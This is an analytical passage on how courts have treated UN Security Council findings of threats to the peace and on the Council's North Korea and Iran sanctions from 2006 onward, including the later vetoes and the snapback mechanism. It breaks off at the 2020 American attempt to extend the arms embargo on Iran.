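The ICJ came closer to the question in 1992. On March 3, Libya sued the United Kingdom and the United States over their demand that it surrender the two Lockerbie suspects, and asked the court to forbid any pressure on it while the cases were pending. The United Kingdom objected that such an order would "fetter the Security Council". The hearings ended on March 28, and three days later the Council adopted Resolution 748, which found a threat to the peace and ordered Libya to comply.

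On April 14 the ICJ refused Libya's request, by eleven votes to five in the British case. In *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992), the court reasoned that Libya and Britain had to carry out the Council's decisions, that this duty extended "prima facie" (on first appearance) to Resolution 748, and that the duty prevailed over the Montreal Convention. The judges stressed that they were not ruling definitively on the resolution's legal effect.

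The judges were divided in their individual opinions. Acting President Oda thought the Council had acted hastily and must have known that a ruling was coming. Judge Bedjaoui, dissenting, wrote that the resolution had "annihilated" rights that deserved protection, but that it had to be presumed valid at that stage. Judge Weeramantry also dissented, but he agreed with the majority's deference to the Council and called a finding of a threat "entirely within the discretion of the Council".

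Thomas Franck, a law professor at New York University, thought the majority had assumed a right of review and used it softly in the Council's favor. He may be right, but the judges presumed the resolution was valid and did not test it. They could have tested it later, because in 1998 the ICJ ruled that it had jurisdiction and rejected the argument that the Council's resolutions had made Libya's claims inadmissible. But Libya and the two governments settled their dispute and dropped the cases in 2003, so the judges never ruled on the Council's finding.

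### The Tadić decisions

The fullest judicial discussion of Article 39 came from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the Council had created. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was the first person to stand trial there. His lawyers argued that the Council had no power to set up a criminal court and that the ICTY therefore could not try him.

In the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion on Jurisdiction* (1995), three trial judges refused to examine the argument. They said that only the Council could decide the political questions of whether there was a threat and whether a tribunal would help. The defense had warned that a Council that no court could review could invent absurd crimes, such as having white hair. The judges answered that the ICTY tried only well-established crimes and that extreme examples proved little. They also said that the Council may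 not act arbitrarily or for an ulterior purpose, but that a legal limit does not give a court the power to enforce it.

The ICTY's Appeals Chamber disagreed in October 1995. It held that it could assess whether the Council's acts were lawful when it needed to do so to establish its own authority to hear a case. It did not claim a general power of review, and Judge Li objected even to this limited one. The other judges then examined the Council's decision in two steps.

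1. On Article 39, they said that a threat to the peace is a more political idea than an act of aggression, and that the Council has wide discretion over it. The discretion still has limits, set at least by the Charter's purposes and principles. They did not need to find the exact boundary, because there was plainly an armed conflict in the former Yugoslavia.
2. On Article 41, they held that a criminal tribunal can be a measure short of force even though the article does not list one. The choice of means and the judgment of how well they work belong to the Council.

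The Tadić appeal is the best authority for a legal limit on determinations, but the outcome of the case did not depend on its remarks about that limit. The judges were ruling on whether their own court was lawful, which gave them a reason to claim the power to decide that question and an even stronger reason to find that the court was lawful. Trial judges at the tribunal for Rwanda took a different view in 1997. In the case of Joseph Kanyabashi, they called the Council's assessment of when to act "not justiciable", meaning unsuitable for a court to decide.

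### The Kadi judgments

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, instead went to the EU's courts to challenge the EU regulation that froze his assets. In October 2001 a Security Council committee had put him on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda or the Taliban, and the regulation copied that list. Kadi had no hearing and did not see the evidence.

Kadi lost in 2005, when the lower court held that it could not review the Council's decisions even indirectly, except to check them against *jus cogens*, and found no breach. In September 2008 the EU's highest court reversed that ruling, holding that EU judges must review any EU law against fundamental rights, including a law that carries out a Council resolution. The regulation had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to effective judicial protection and to property. The court therefore annulled it as far as it concerned him, but kept it in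 force for three months to let the EU correct the defects.

The judges wrote that a ruling against the EU regulation would not "entail any challenge to the primacy of that resolution in international law". As *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* explains, they acted like a national court applying its own constitution, which leaves the state's international duties unchanged. The EU then sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and listed him again. In 2013 the court rejected the new listing too, because none of the allegations had enough evidence behind it. By then the Council's committee had removed him from its list.

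Both judgments concerned how the EU treated one man, not the Council's finding that terrorism threatens the peace. Even so, a European government could no longer count on its courts to let it do everything the Council required. The British Supreme Court reached a similar result in January 2010, when it quashed an order the government had made to carry out Resolution 1373. The judges held that the order went further than the resolution required, and that Parliament had not given ministers the power to make it.

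### Is a threat whatever the Council calls one?

Some lawyers say that a threat to the peace is whatever the Security Council says it is. This is nearly right as a description of who decides. No court has overturned a Council finding of a threat, even when the Council got its facts wrong. On March 11, 2004, hours after the train bombings in Madrid, the Council adopted a resolution that blamed the Basque group ETA and called the attacks a threat to peace. The bombers were Islamist extremists, and the Council never amended the resolution.

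The saying goes too far as a statement of law. The ICJ in 1971 and the Tadić appeal judges in 1995 said that the Charter's purposes and principles limit the Council. The lawyer Ian Brownlie argued that the Council could not use a threat as a pretext for some other aim, such as overthrowing a government or partitioning a state. A determination made in bad faith, or with no factual basis, would probably be unlawful. But it would be difficult to get a court to rule that it was, and some questions would never reach a court.

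| Question | Who can examine it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Council make a binding decision? | Any court whose case depends on it | Interpret the text, the debates and the Charter articles cited |
| Was the finding of a threat arbitrary or a pretext? | The ICJ or another international court, if the question arises in a case; some judges would refuse | Say so in a judgment or opinion, but not annul the resolution |
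| Does a national or EU law that carries out the resolution respect rights? | National and EU courts | Strike down that law, while the state's UN obligation remains |
| Is the danger serious enough, and will the measures work? | Council members | Vote, abstain or veto |

The General Assembly could also ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on a Council determination. Article 96 of the Charter lets the Assembly ask about any legal question, and no state can veto the request. The opinion would not bind the Council, but it would make a dubious finding much harder to defend.

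Governments that doubt a resolution's legality can also refuse to comply. Article 25 obliges them to carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter", which can be read to mean that a decision outside the Council's powers binds nobody. But each state would then judge for itself, and any target of sanctions could call them unlawful. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst take the safer view that states must treat a resolution as valid unless the ICJ or a similar court holds otherwise.

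Resistance has changed the Council's behavior more than court judgments have. After lawsuits and complaints from governments, it created an office in 2006 to receive requests for removal from its sanctions lists and an independent ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests from people on the al-Qaeda list. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* treats these as political concessions, not legal duties. But the lawsuits were part of the pressure for these changes, so the courts had more influence than their limited powers suggest.

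General resolutions depend especially heavily on this kind of cooperation. An arms embargo can largely succeed if a few large suppliers obey it. The Council can find a threat quickly, but it cannot carry out Resolution 1373 or 1540 itself. For that, nearly every parliament has to pass laws, and nearly every government has to pay for inspectors, prosecutors and border guards.

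## The North Korea and Iran sanctions, 2006 to 2017

A country-specific resolution places demands or sanctions on a named state, and it can work if that state's main trading partners carry it out. In 2006 the Security Council turned to such resolutions against the nuclear programs of North Korea and Iran, acting under Chapter VII in both cases. It expressly found that North Korea's nuclear test had created a threat to international peace, but its sanctions resolutions on Iran contain no such finding.

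### From missile launches to a nuclear test

North Korea's 1994 freeze on its plutonium program collapsed in 2002, and in January 2003 the government announced it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA reported the country to the Council that February, as it had in 1993. The Council had responded to the earlier report with the mild Resolution 825, but this time it made no decision. China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States negotiated with North Korea in the six-party talks. In a joint statement in September 2005, North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons, but the talks soon stalled.

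On July 5, 2006, North Korea fired seven missiles, including a long-range one that failed soon after launch. Japan wanted a resolution under Chapter VII, and China threatened to veto it. On July 15, all fifteen members voted for a compromise, Resolution 1695. In the preamble, the UN Security Council (2006) repeated the general statement from Resolution 1540 that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". It expressed "grave concern" at the launches because such missiles could carry those weapons. The Council cited its "special responsibility" for peace instead of Chapter VII, and it did not find that the launches themselves were a threat.

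North Korea announced its first nuclear test on October 9. Five days later, the Council adopted Resolution 1718, again unanimously. A press release from the United Nations (2006) contains the text and debate. The Council repeated the general sentence on proliferation and added a finding about this case. It expressed concern that the test had "generated increased tension in the region and beyond", and determined "therefore that there is a clear threat to international peace and security". In the next line, it invoked Chapter VII and Article 41.

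The word "therefore" ties the threat to the tension that the test caused, so the Council did not have to show that North Korea meant to use a bomb or even had a working one. The Council said only that North Korea "claimed" to have conducted a test. The United States did not confirm that the explosion was nuclear until two days after the vote, and it put the force at less than a kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's. To find that North Korea had attacked anyone, a court would have needed far better evidence, and the conduct would have had to be much more serious.

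In Resolution 1718, the Council decided that North Korea "shall abandon all nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes" completely, verifiably and irreversibly, along with its other weapons of mass destruction and its ballistic missiles. It banned the sale of heavy weapons, weapons technology and luxury goods to the country, froze the assets of people and companies behind the programs, and barred the people responsible from traveling. It also created a committee of all fifteen Council members to keep the sanctions lists.

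### Obligations without a treaty

North Korea argued that it had left the NPT lawfully, and it may have been right. The treaty lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, and nobody else has the power to check that decision. Paulus and Müller (2006), in *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test*, conclude that the Council probably did not treat the withdrawal as void. The Council demanded that North Korea return to the NPT, which they think was the first time it had told a state to join a particular treaty.

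The Council also ordered North Korea to follow the rules that bind non-nuclear members of the NPT, whether or not it returned to the treaty. North Korea's duty therefore came from the resolution and the UN Charter. Paulus and Müller point out that this left the country worse off than a treaty member, since a state can withdraw from the NPT but cannot lawfully escape a Chapter VII decision.

In 1991 the Council decided that Iraq "shall unconditionally agree" not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 2006 it dropped the language of consent and stated what North Korea had to do. This is the clearest example of the Council's power to limit a country's weapons without that country's agreement. The International Court of Justice had said in 1986 that no general rule limits a state's armaments, and North Korea was probably no longer bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the Council could create a new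 limit solely by finding a threat to the peace.

North Korea's ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, immediately rejected the resolution. He called the Council "gangster-like" for punishing his country while ignoring what he described as American threats of nuclear attack, and said the test was meant to strengthen self-defense. He added that North Korea would consider any increase in American pressure a declaration of war, then walked out. The American ambassador, John Bolton, compared this to Nikita Khrushchev pounding his shoe on the podium, and Russia's ambassador asked members to avoid inappropriate analogies, "even in the heat of emotion".

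### Eleven years of renewed findings

The Council added to these sanctions after most of North Korea's later nuclear tests and major missile launches. The table's last column distinguishes a finding about North Korea from the general sentence on proliferation, which is easy to mistake for such a finding.

| Resolution | Trigger | Main measures and caps | Finding of a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1695 (July 2006) | Seven missile launches | A demand to suspend missile work; a duty on states to keep missile parts from North Korea | General sentence only |
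| 1718 (October 2006) | First nuclear test | Bans on heavy weapons, weapons technology and luxury goods; asset freezes and travel bans | New finding of a "clear threat" |
| 1874 (June 2009) | Second nuclear test | Bans on all arms exports and most arms imports; cargo inspections; a panel of experts | Renewed, with general sentence |
| 2087 (January 2013) | Rocket launch of December 2012 | Four people and six organizations added to the sanctions lists | Neither |
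| 2094 (March 2013) | Third nuclear test | Controls on banking and bulk cash; mandatory inspection of suspicious cargo | Renewed, with general sentence |
| 2270 (March 2016) | Fourth nuclear test and a rocket launch | Inspection of all cargo; bans on aviation fuel and mineral exports, with an exception for some coal and iron | Renewed, with general sentence |
| 2321 (November 2016) | Fifth nuclear test | Coal exports capped at about $400 million or 7.5 million tonnes a year, whichever is lower | Renewed, with general sentence |
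| 2371 (August 2017) | Two intercontinental missile launches | Full bans on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood | Renewed, with general sentence |
| 2375 (September 2017) | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; refined petroleum imports capped at 2 million barrels a year | Renewed, with general sentence |
| 2397 (December 2017) | Another intercontinental missile launch | Refined petroleum capped at 500,000 barrels a year and crude oil at 4 million; workers abroad sent home within 24 months | Renewed, with general sentence |

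The Council used standard wording to renew its findings. In Resolution 1874, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council, Acting Unanimously, Condemns in Strongest Terms* (2009), it determined that "there continues to exist a clear threat". It used the same words in *Resolution 2094 (2013)*, *Resolution 2321 (2016)*, and *Resolution 2397 (2017)*. "Continues" links each finding to the one in 2006, but the Council still made a new finding each time before it imposed new measures.

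Resolution 2087 (2013) is the exception, because it contains no finding of a threat and does not mention Chapter VII. North Korea said it had launched a satellite, and the Council opened by recognizing the freedom of all states to explore outer space. It then condemned the launch because the rocket used ballistic missile technology, which earlier resolutions had forbidden. The Council used the word "determines" only to extend the sanctions lists, which it could do because it had reserved the right in 2006 to add names and goods. Resolution 2087 can therefore rest on the finding in Resolution 1718, and the omission of a new finding did little to weaken its legal basis.

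The Council can also turn the general sentence into a determination by changing the verb. In March 2016 it extended the mandate of the expert panel on North Korea. The text, in a United Nations press release, begins "Determining that proliferation", says that it "continues to constitute a threat to international peace and security", and then cites Article 41. The Council evidently thought a finding about proliferation in general was enough for this routine decision on one country.

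### From weapons parts to the whole economy

In the early resolutions, the Council focused on goods North Korea could use in weapons. By 2017 it was also blocking trade in seafood and textiles. The Council gave its reason in the preamble of Resolution 2397, acknowledging that income from this trade and from North Korean workers abroad contributed to the nuclear and missile programs. By that reasoning, almost any export can be part of the threat, since a government can spend money from any source on weapons.

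China bought most of North Korea's exports, so the Council's sanctions could go only as far as China agreed. In Resolution 2270 the Council banned coal exports but exempted coal sold for people's "livelihood", and Chinese imports continued. 38 North's *Recycling the Playbook* (2016) says critics were wrong to call the exemption a loophole, because China had wanted it and treated it as a key feature. After the fifth nuclear test, American and Chinese diplomats replaced the exemption with a fixed cap on coal exports. According to UN News' *Security Council strengthens measures against DPRK’s nuclear, ballistic missile activities* (2016), buyers had to report their purchases every month, and all states had to stop buying once the total reached 95 percent of the limit.

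A limit in tonnes was a clear improvement, because anyone with honest figures could add up the shipments, whereas it was hard to prove that a particular shipload of coal paid for missiles and not for food. But the figures were unreliable. By December 2017 the Council was complaining that North Korea exported coal through "deceptive maritime practices", obtained fuel by transferring it between ships at sea, and switched off the tracking systems on its vessels.

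In Resolution 2397, the Council also decided that it "will take action to restrict further the export to the DPRK of petroleum" if North Korea tested another nuclear device or launched another missile of intercontinental range. This was a firmer promise than the "significant measures" it had threatened before, but the members would still have to vote to lower the cap.

### How Iran's program reached the Council

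In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water facility at Arak. IAEA inspectors then learned that the government had hidden nuclear work from them for nearly two decades. Enrichment can make fuel for a power station or, if continued long enough, material for a bomb. Iran said its program was peaceful and that Article IV of the NPT gave it an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy.

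In November 2003, after talks with France, Germany and the United Kingdom, Iran agreed to suspend enrichment while the inspectors did their work. It sometimes broke the terms. It signed a more detailed agreement a year later, but in August 2005 it removed the IAEA's seals from a plant at Esfahan that prepared uranium for enrichment. On September 24, 2005, the agency's Board of Governors found that Iran's past failures to report its activities amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Twenty-two members voted for the finding, Venezuela voted against, and twelve abstained, including Russia and China.

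The Board waited more than four months before reporting the case to the Council. It voted to do so on February 4, 2006, after Iran prepared to resume enrichment research at Natanz, and this time Russia and China supported the move. The Board also called on Iran to suspend enrichment again.

The Board decides whether a state has kept its agreement with the inspectors, and the Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace. The answers can differ, because a minor breach might threaten nobody and a state outside every treaty might be very dangerous. The IAEA had said only that it could not yet rule out undeclared activities in Iran. Spies and Burroughs (2006), of the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy, noted that the same was then true of forty other countries, including Canada. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because Iran had spent years hiding an enrichment program and Canada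 had not.

The Board's request also created a legal problem. Iran said its suspension had been voluntary, and the IAEA itself had described such steps as confidence-building measures. Reed (2006), in the Carnegie Endowment article *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims*, agrees that neither the NPT nor the agency's statute allowed the IAEA to order a state to stop enriching, which only the Council could do.

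### Sanctions without a stated threat

The Council adopted Resolution 1696 on July 31, 2006, by fourteen votes to one. It demanded that Iran suspend enrichment and reprocessing (the separation of plutonium from used fuel) by August 31. Qatar voted against because it wanted to wait for Iran's reply, promised for August 22, to an offer of incentives. It also objected to adding to the tension while the region was "in flames", with a war under way in Lebanon.

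The Council said it was acting under Article 40, on provisional measures, "in order to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA". Earlier drafts had described the Council as "mindful" of the threat that Iran's program posed. According to Spies and Burroughs, the negotiators removed the word "threat" and also a reference to Article 39, reportedly because Russia feared that the reference could eventually lead to the use of force. The operative paragraph on enrichment "demands" a suspension and does not use the word "decides".

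Iran continued to enrich uranium, and on December 23 all fifteen Council members, including Qatar, voted for Resolution 1737. The text is in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006). This time the Council acted under Article 41, ordering states to block the supply of equipment for enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water work and nuclear-capable missiles, and to freeze the assets of listed people and companies. It also told Iran to stop work on the heavy-water reactor at Arak, which Resolution 1696 had left out even though such reactors are well suited to making plutonium for bombs.

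The Council used weaker language about Iran in Resolution 1737 than in Resolution 1718, where it had found a clear threat. It was "concerned by the proliferation risks presented by the Iranian nuclear programme" and "mindful of its primary responsibility" for international peace. It also left out the general statement that proliferation threatens international peace, which it had included in the North Korea resolution ten weeks earlier.

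The Council also demanded more of North Korea, which had to abandon its program irreversibly, than of Iran, which had to suspend part of its program until the Council was satisfied. The Council recalled Iran's right under the NPT to peaceful nuclear energy and promised to suspend the sanctions if Iran suspended enrichment. China's ambassador called the measures against Iran "limited and reversible". These differences fit the state of the two programs in 2006, since North Korea had announced that it had a bomb and Iran had only a small enrichment program that it called civilian.

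The Council then tightened the sanctions three times, each time under Article 41 and with the same wording about proliferation risks:

- **Resolution 1747 (March 2007)** banned Iranian arms exports and added more names to the asset freeze, including Bank Sepah, for its support of the missile program. All members voted in favor.
- **Resolution 1803 (March 2008)** introduced travel bans and called for caution in dealings with Iranian banks and for inspections of some cargo. Indonesia abstained.
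- **Resolution 1929 (June 2010)** banned the sale of tanks, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons to Iran, and told Iran to stop work on ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons. Brazil and Turkey voted against, and Lebanon abstained.

### The missing determination

Lawyers disagree about what follows when the Council imposes measures under Chapter VII without first stating that a threat exists.

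In Reed's view, the Council made the finding by acting. She writes that Iran tried to argue that its enrichment was no threat and therefore lay outside the Council's jurisdiction, but that Article 39 leaves that judgment to the Council, which made it "by penning Resolution 1696". She may be right, because the Charter prescribes no form of words for a determination. But her argument is close to circular, since any use of Chapter VII would then show that the Council had met the conditions for using it.

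John Bolton had defended looser wording in July 2006, six days before the vote on Resolution 1696. He told reporters that a resolution did not need an "abbra cadabra" to be binding, and that such a formula "may be good practice, but it's not a requirement". He was largely right about binding force, since the Namibia opinion had not required any set formula. But the Council can impose sanctions under Article 41 only after making a finding under Article 39, and a clear intention to bind does not settle whether it has made one.

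Michael Wood and Eran Sthoeger, who wrote *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, want the Council to make an explicit determination before it imposes measures. The Charter's drafters intended this order even for provisional measures under Article 40. Belgium likewise said in 1947 that the Council could not apply Article 40 to the fighting in Indonesia without a finding under Article 39. Wood and Sthoeger do not conclude that the Iran resolutions were void, and they treat the demand in Resolution 1696 as binding. They note that when the Council endorsed a nuclear agreement in Resolution 2231 of 2015, it spoke of releasing Iran from its "obligations" under Resolution 1696.

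Iran and its supporters draw the harsher conclusion that the sanctions had no legal basis. Their simplest argument is that Article 41 requires a threat, and the Council found none. Spies and Burroughs, who criticized the Council but also urged Iran to suspend enrichment, argued that the facts gave "no basis" for finding a threat at all. They wrote that Iran was several years from being able to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, and probably a decade from a deliverable arsenal.

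That goes too far, because a distant danger can still be a threat to the peace. The Council had already found a threat in arms purchases by South Africa and in weapons that terrorists might one day acquire. It could reasonably have found one in a program that Iran had hidden for nearly two decades and refused to suspend. When a danger is distant, the Council has good reason to prefer mild measures, and those it imposed in 2006 were fairly mild.

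Spies and Burroughs also suggested that in Resolution 1696 the Council may have been developing a new kind of decision, between Chapter VI and Chapter VII, for states that break non-proliferation rules without threatening the peace. Article 25 would then make the Council's demands binding without any finding. This reading could support an order to Iran to suspend enrichment, but it fits the asset freezes and trade bans of Resolution 1737 much less well, because the Council imposed those under Article 41.

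Iran's official protest, *Letter dated 23 December 2006 from the Permanent Representative* (Zarif, 2006), called the sanctions "groundless" and the demand for suspension "unlawful". Mohammad Javad Zarif, then Iran's ambassador to the UN, complained that the Council was punishing an NPT member that denied wanting nuclear weapons while ignoring Israel's arsenal, which he called an "actual threat to international peace and security". He also recalled that the Council had not treated Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980 as such a threat. He did not argue that the resolution lacked a determination under Article 39.

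The letter's most interesting evidence is a British document from March 2006, in which the political director of the Foreign Office told his French, German and American counterparts that they might need to answer Iran's argument that suspension was voluntary, and could do so "by making the voluntary suspension a mandatory requirement". The document shows that the Western governments wanted a binding order months before the vote. Zarif presented it as proof of a scheme to take away Iran's rights, but turning a request into an obligation is an ordinary use of Chapter VII. It would be improper only if the Council had no threat to address or used one as a pretext.

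Zarif had a better point about intentions. He quoted American officials who had predicted in 1992 that Iran could have a bomb by 2000, and noted that American intelligence now gave a date no earlier than 2015. An explicit finding would have required Council members to say what they thought the danger was, which would have given Iran something definite to dispute, though it would not have made such forecasts more accurate.

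Resolution 1737 is best read as making an implied determination. The Council chose an article that presupposes a finding, mentioned both a risk and its responsibility for peace, and adopted the resolution unanimously. The main difficulty is that negotiators took such a finding out of the draft, which makes it awkward to read one into the final text. But Russia reportedly wanted it removed to avoid a path to war, and its ambassador later supported sanctions under Article 41. He does not seem to have doubted that the Council could impose them.

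The omission still makes the Iran sanctions a weaker legal precedent. A lawyer can cite Resolution 1718 for the proposition that a nuclear test created a threat to the peace, but cannot cite the Iran sanctions for the same proposition about an enrichment program that its owner calls civilian. The sanctions are useful as a political precedent because they show that the Council was willing to restrict such a program.

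### No armed attack and no permission to use force

The Council did not call North Korea's or Iran's program an armed attack in any of these resolutions, nor did it authorize states to use force against either program. The members were careful about this because the United States and the United Kingdom had relied on Resolution 1441 to invade Iraq. By citing Article 41, which covers only measures short of armed force, the Council ruled out a repeat of that argument. It added in Resolution 1718 that "further decisions will be required" for any additional measures, and Paulus and Müller read both passages as a deliberate response to the invasion of Iraq.

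Russia and China repeated the point when they explained their votes. Russia's ambassador said the measures in Resolution 1737 should not permit the use of force. In the preamble of Resolution 1929, the Council stressed that nothing in the resolution compelled states to take actions beyond its scope, "including the use of force or the threat of force".

The rules on searching ships show how closely members guarded this limit. In 2006 the Council only called for cargo inspections consistent with international law, and China objected even to that. Resolution 1874 called on states to inspect suspicious ships on the high seas, but only with the consent of the country whose flag the ship flew. A country that refused had to send its ship to a port for inspection. Arms Control Today reported that China had insisted on excluding forcible boarding, and that North Korea would have treated boarding as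 an act of war. In September 2017 an early American draft would have let states use force to search certain ships at sea, but Resolution 2375 still required consent. Three months later, the Council told states to seize ships in their ports that were involved in banned trade.

A government therefore cannot claim that these resolutions authorized it to bomb a reactor or an enrichment plant, or that they recognized a right of self-defense. The Council recognized that right in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and again in Resolution 1368, after September 11, but not in response to North Korea's tests or Iran's centrifuges.

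The resolutions' silence does not mean the Council ruled out self-defense against either country. South Korea could still have defended itself if North Korea had attacked, whatever the resolutions said. Because the resolutions did not mention anticipatory self-defense, members who disagreed about it could all vote for them. The Council also left any authorization of force to a later vote.

Article 41 allows measures such as the oil cap in Resolution 2397, and economic pressure of this kind is not an armed attack under the test in the *Nicaragua* case. North Korea's foreign ministry called the resolution an act of war, and its ambassador had threatened in 2006 to call American pressure one, but these statements did not change the law.

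### Did the sanctions slow either program?

Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building a nuclear arsenal. It carried out six nuclear tests between October 2006 and September 2017. The first had a yield below one kiloton, and most estimates for the last are above 100 kilotons. In 2017 it also launched missiles that could probably reach the mainland United States. At the UN Security Council (2016) meeting on Resolution 2321, one speaker described the sanctions as the toughest the Council had ever imposed, and said members had to assume North Korea made technical progress "with each test or launch".

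On the day the Council adopted Resolution 2094, Stephen Bosworth, a former US envoy on North Korea, told senators that the United States should not be "under any illusions" about sanctions, Davenport reports in *UN Imposes New Sanctions on N. Korea*.

The program might have grown faster without the sanctions, so this record does not prove that they had no effect. For the first ten years they were fairly narrow, and China enforced them loosely. The measures of 2016 and 2017 were much harsher. South Korea's central bank estimated that North Korea's economy shrank by 3.5 percent in 2017 and by 4.1 percent in 2018, when its exports collapsed. But by then the government had tested its most powerful bomb and its longest-range missiles. Economic damage is also a poor measure of success, because the government could protect the weapons program and leave ordinary people to bear the shortages. The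 Council noted in Resolution 2397 that 41 percent of the population was undernourished.

Diplomacy produced the clearest pause in North Korea's nuclear program. In February 2007, four months after Resolution 1718, North Korea agreed to shut down its reactor at Yongbyon, and inspectors confirmed the shutdown that July. Sanctions may have helped, but North Korea also received fuel oil and got back about $25 million that an American measure had frozen in a Macau bank. North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009, after the Council criticized its rocket launch, and tested its second bomb the next month.

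Iran's enrichment program also grew under sanctions. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges at Natanz when the Council adopted Resolution 1737 and about 19,000 in its enrichment plants by late 2013, though many of them were not running. But the Council's expert panel on Iran reported in 2012 that sanctions were slowing Iran's purchases of some critical items. This is plausible, because Iran struggled to obtain special steel and carbon fiber for more advanced centrifuges. It is hard to tell how much sanctions delayed the program, because the Stuxnet computer worm also destroyed about a thousand centrifuges and assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists.

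The effect on weapons work is even harder to trace. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003, mainly because of international pressure. That pressure included inspections, the threat of a referral to the Council and, probably, the American invasion of neighboring Iraq. If the agencies were right, Iran stopped the most dangerous work three years before the Council imposed any sanctions.

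Sanctions had more influence on the negotiations. Iran's crude oil exports fell by roughly half between 2011 and 2013, and in July 2015 Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and give up almost all of its enriched uranium. American and European oil and banking sanctions did most of the economic damage, but the UN resolutions helped those governments persuade banks and buyers in other countries to cooperate. The agreement also allowed Iran to keep enriching uranium, which the Council had denied it since 2006.

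## Vetoes, disputed sanctions and strikes on Iran, 2018 to 2026

The Security Council last tightened its sanctions on North Korea in December 2017, when all fifteen members voted in favor. Since then China and Russia have blocked new measures against North Korea, and they deny that UN sanctions on Iran are still in force. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a wider war in February 2026. Both times they claimed self-defense and did not ask the Council for permission.

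### The vetoes on North Korea

North Korea stopped testing long-range missiles in 2018, while Kim Jong Un was meeting President Donald Trump. China and Russia thought the Council should ease sanctions in response and circulated draft resolutions in 2019 and 2021, but the United States and its allies refused. North Korea launched an intercontinental missile again in March 2022.

In Resolution 2397 the Council had promised it "will take action" to cut North Korea's fuel supply after such a launch. The United States therefore proposed lowering the yearly cap on crude oil from 4 million barrels to 3 million, and the cap on refined petroleum from 500,000 barrels to 375,000. On May 26, 2022, thirteen members voted for the draft, but China and Russia vetoed it. No member had vetoed a resolution on North Korea since the Council began imposing sanctions in 2006.

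The two governments argued that more sanctions would hurt civilians and would not bring North Korea back to talks. Their argument had some merit, since more than fifteen years of sanctions had not stopped the program. But the promise they had voted for in 2017 did not depend on whether sanctions were working. Council members can break such a promise at the next vote, because no rule obliges them to vote in favor.

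A month before the veto, the General Assembly had decided to hold a debate whenever a permanent member casts one. At the first such debate, on June 8, China and Russia defended their vetoes. They drew considerable criticism but faced no other consequences.

The next veto ended the mandate of the panel of experts that had investigated violations of the North Korea sanctions since 2009. The panel reported to the Council, which had renewed its mandate every year. On March 28, 2024, thirteen members voted for another year, China abstained and Russia vetoed the draft, so the panel closed at the end of April. Russia said it had wanted the Council to set an end date for the sanctions. It also had a more direct interest, because the experts were examining evidence that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, in breach of resolutions it had voted for. Russia could still vote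 because the Charter's duty to abstain does not cover decisions under Chapter VII.

The veto left all the sanctions in place. They have no end date, so only a new resolution can remove them, and the United States, France or the United Kingdom could veto it. The Council now cannot tighten or relax the sanctions unless one side changes its position.

In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea, Japan, France and the United Kingdom, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work outside the UN. In its first report, in May 2025, the team wrote that Russian ships had carried up to 9 million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition from North Korea in 2024. The team can publish freely, whereas the UN experts had to send their findings through a committee that included Russia and China. But its members are the United States and American allies,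 so its reports are easy to dismiss, and no Council resolution asks other countries to answer its questions.

### How snapback works

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear program and allow inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in Resolution 2231. It also agreed to end its six earlier resolutions on Iran once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps under the deal, which the IAEA did in January 2016. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on October 18, 2025.

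The Western governments feared that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The solution was snapback, a procedure that restores the old sanctions unless the Council votes to keep them lifted:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant. No other government has to agree.
2. The Council has thirty days to vote on a draft resolution that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member has submitted a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
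3. If the Council adopts the draft, the relief continues. If it does not, all six earlier resolutions apply again at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

A veto normally keeps things as they are. Under snapback, however, sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted, so a veto can only help to restore them. Russia and China would have had nothing useful to veto, because they would have supported the only draft before them. France, the United Kingdom or the United States could veto that draft, so any one of them could restore the sanctions against the wishes of the other fourteen members.

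The Council cited Article 41 for each of these steps but, as in its earlier resolutions on Iran, did not state that Iran's program was a threat to the peace. Snapback therefore restored sanctions that had been imposed without that determination.

### The American attempt of 2020

Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. On August 14, 2020, the United States asked the Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was due to end that October. Only the United States and the Dominican Republic voted yes, while China and Russia voted no and eleven members abstained.

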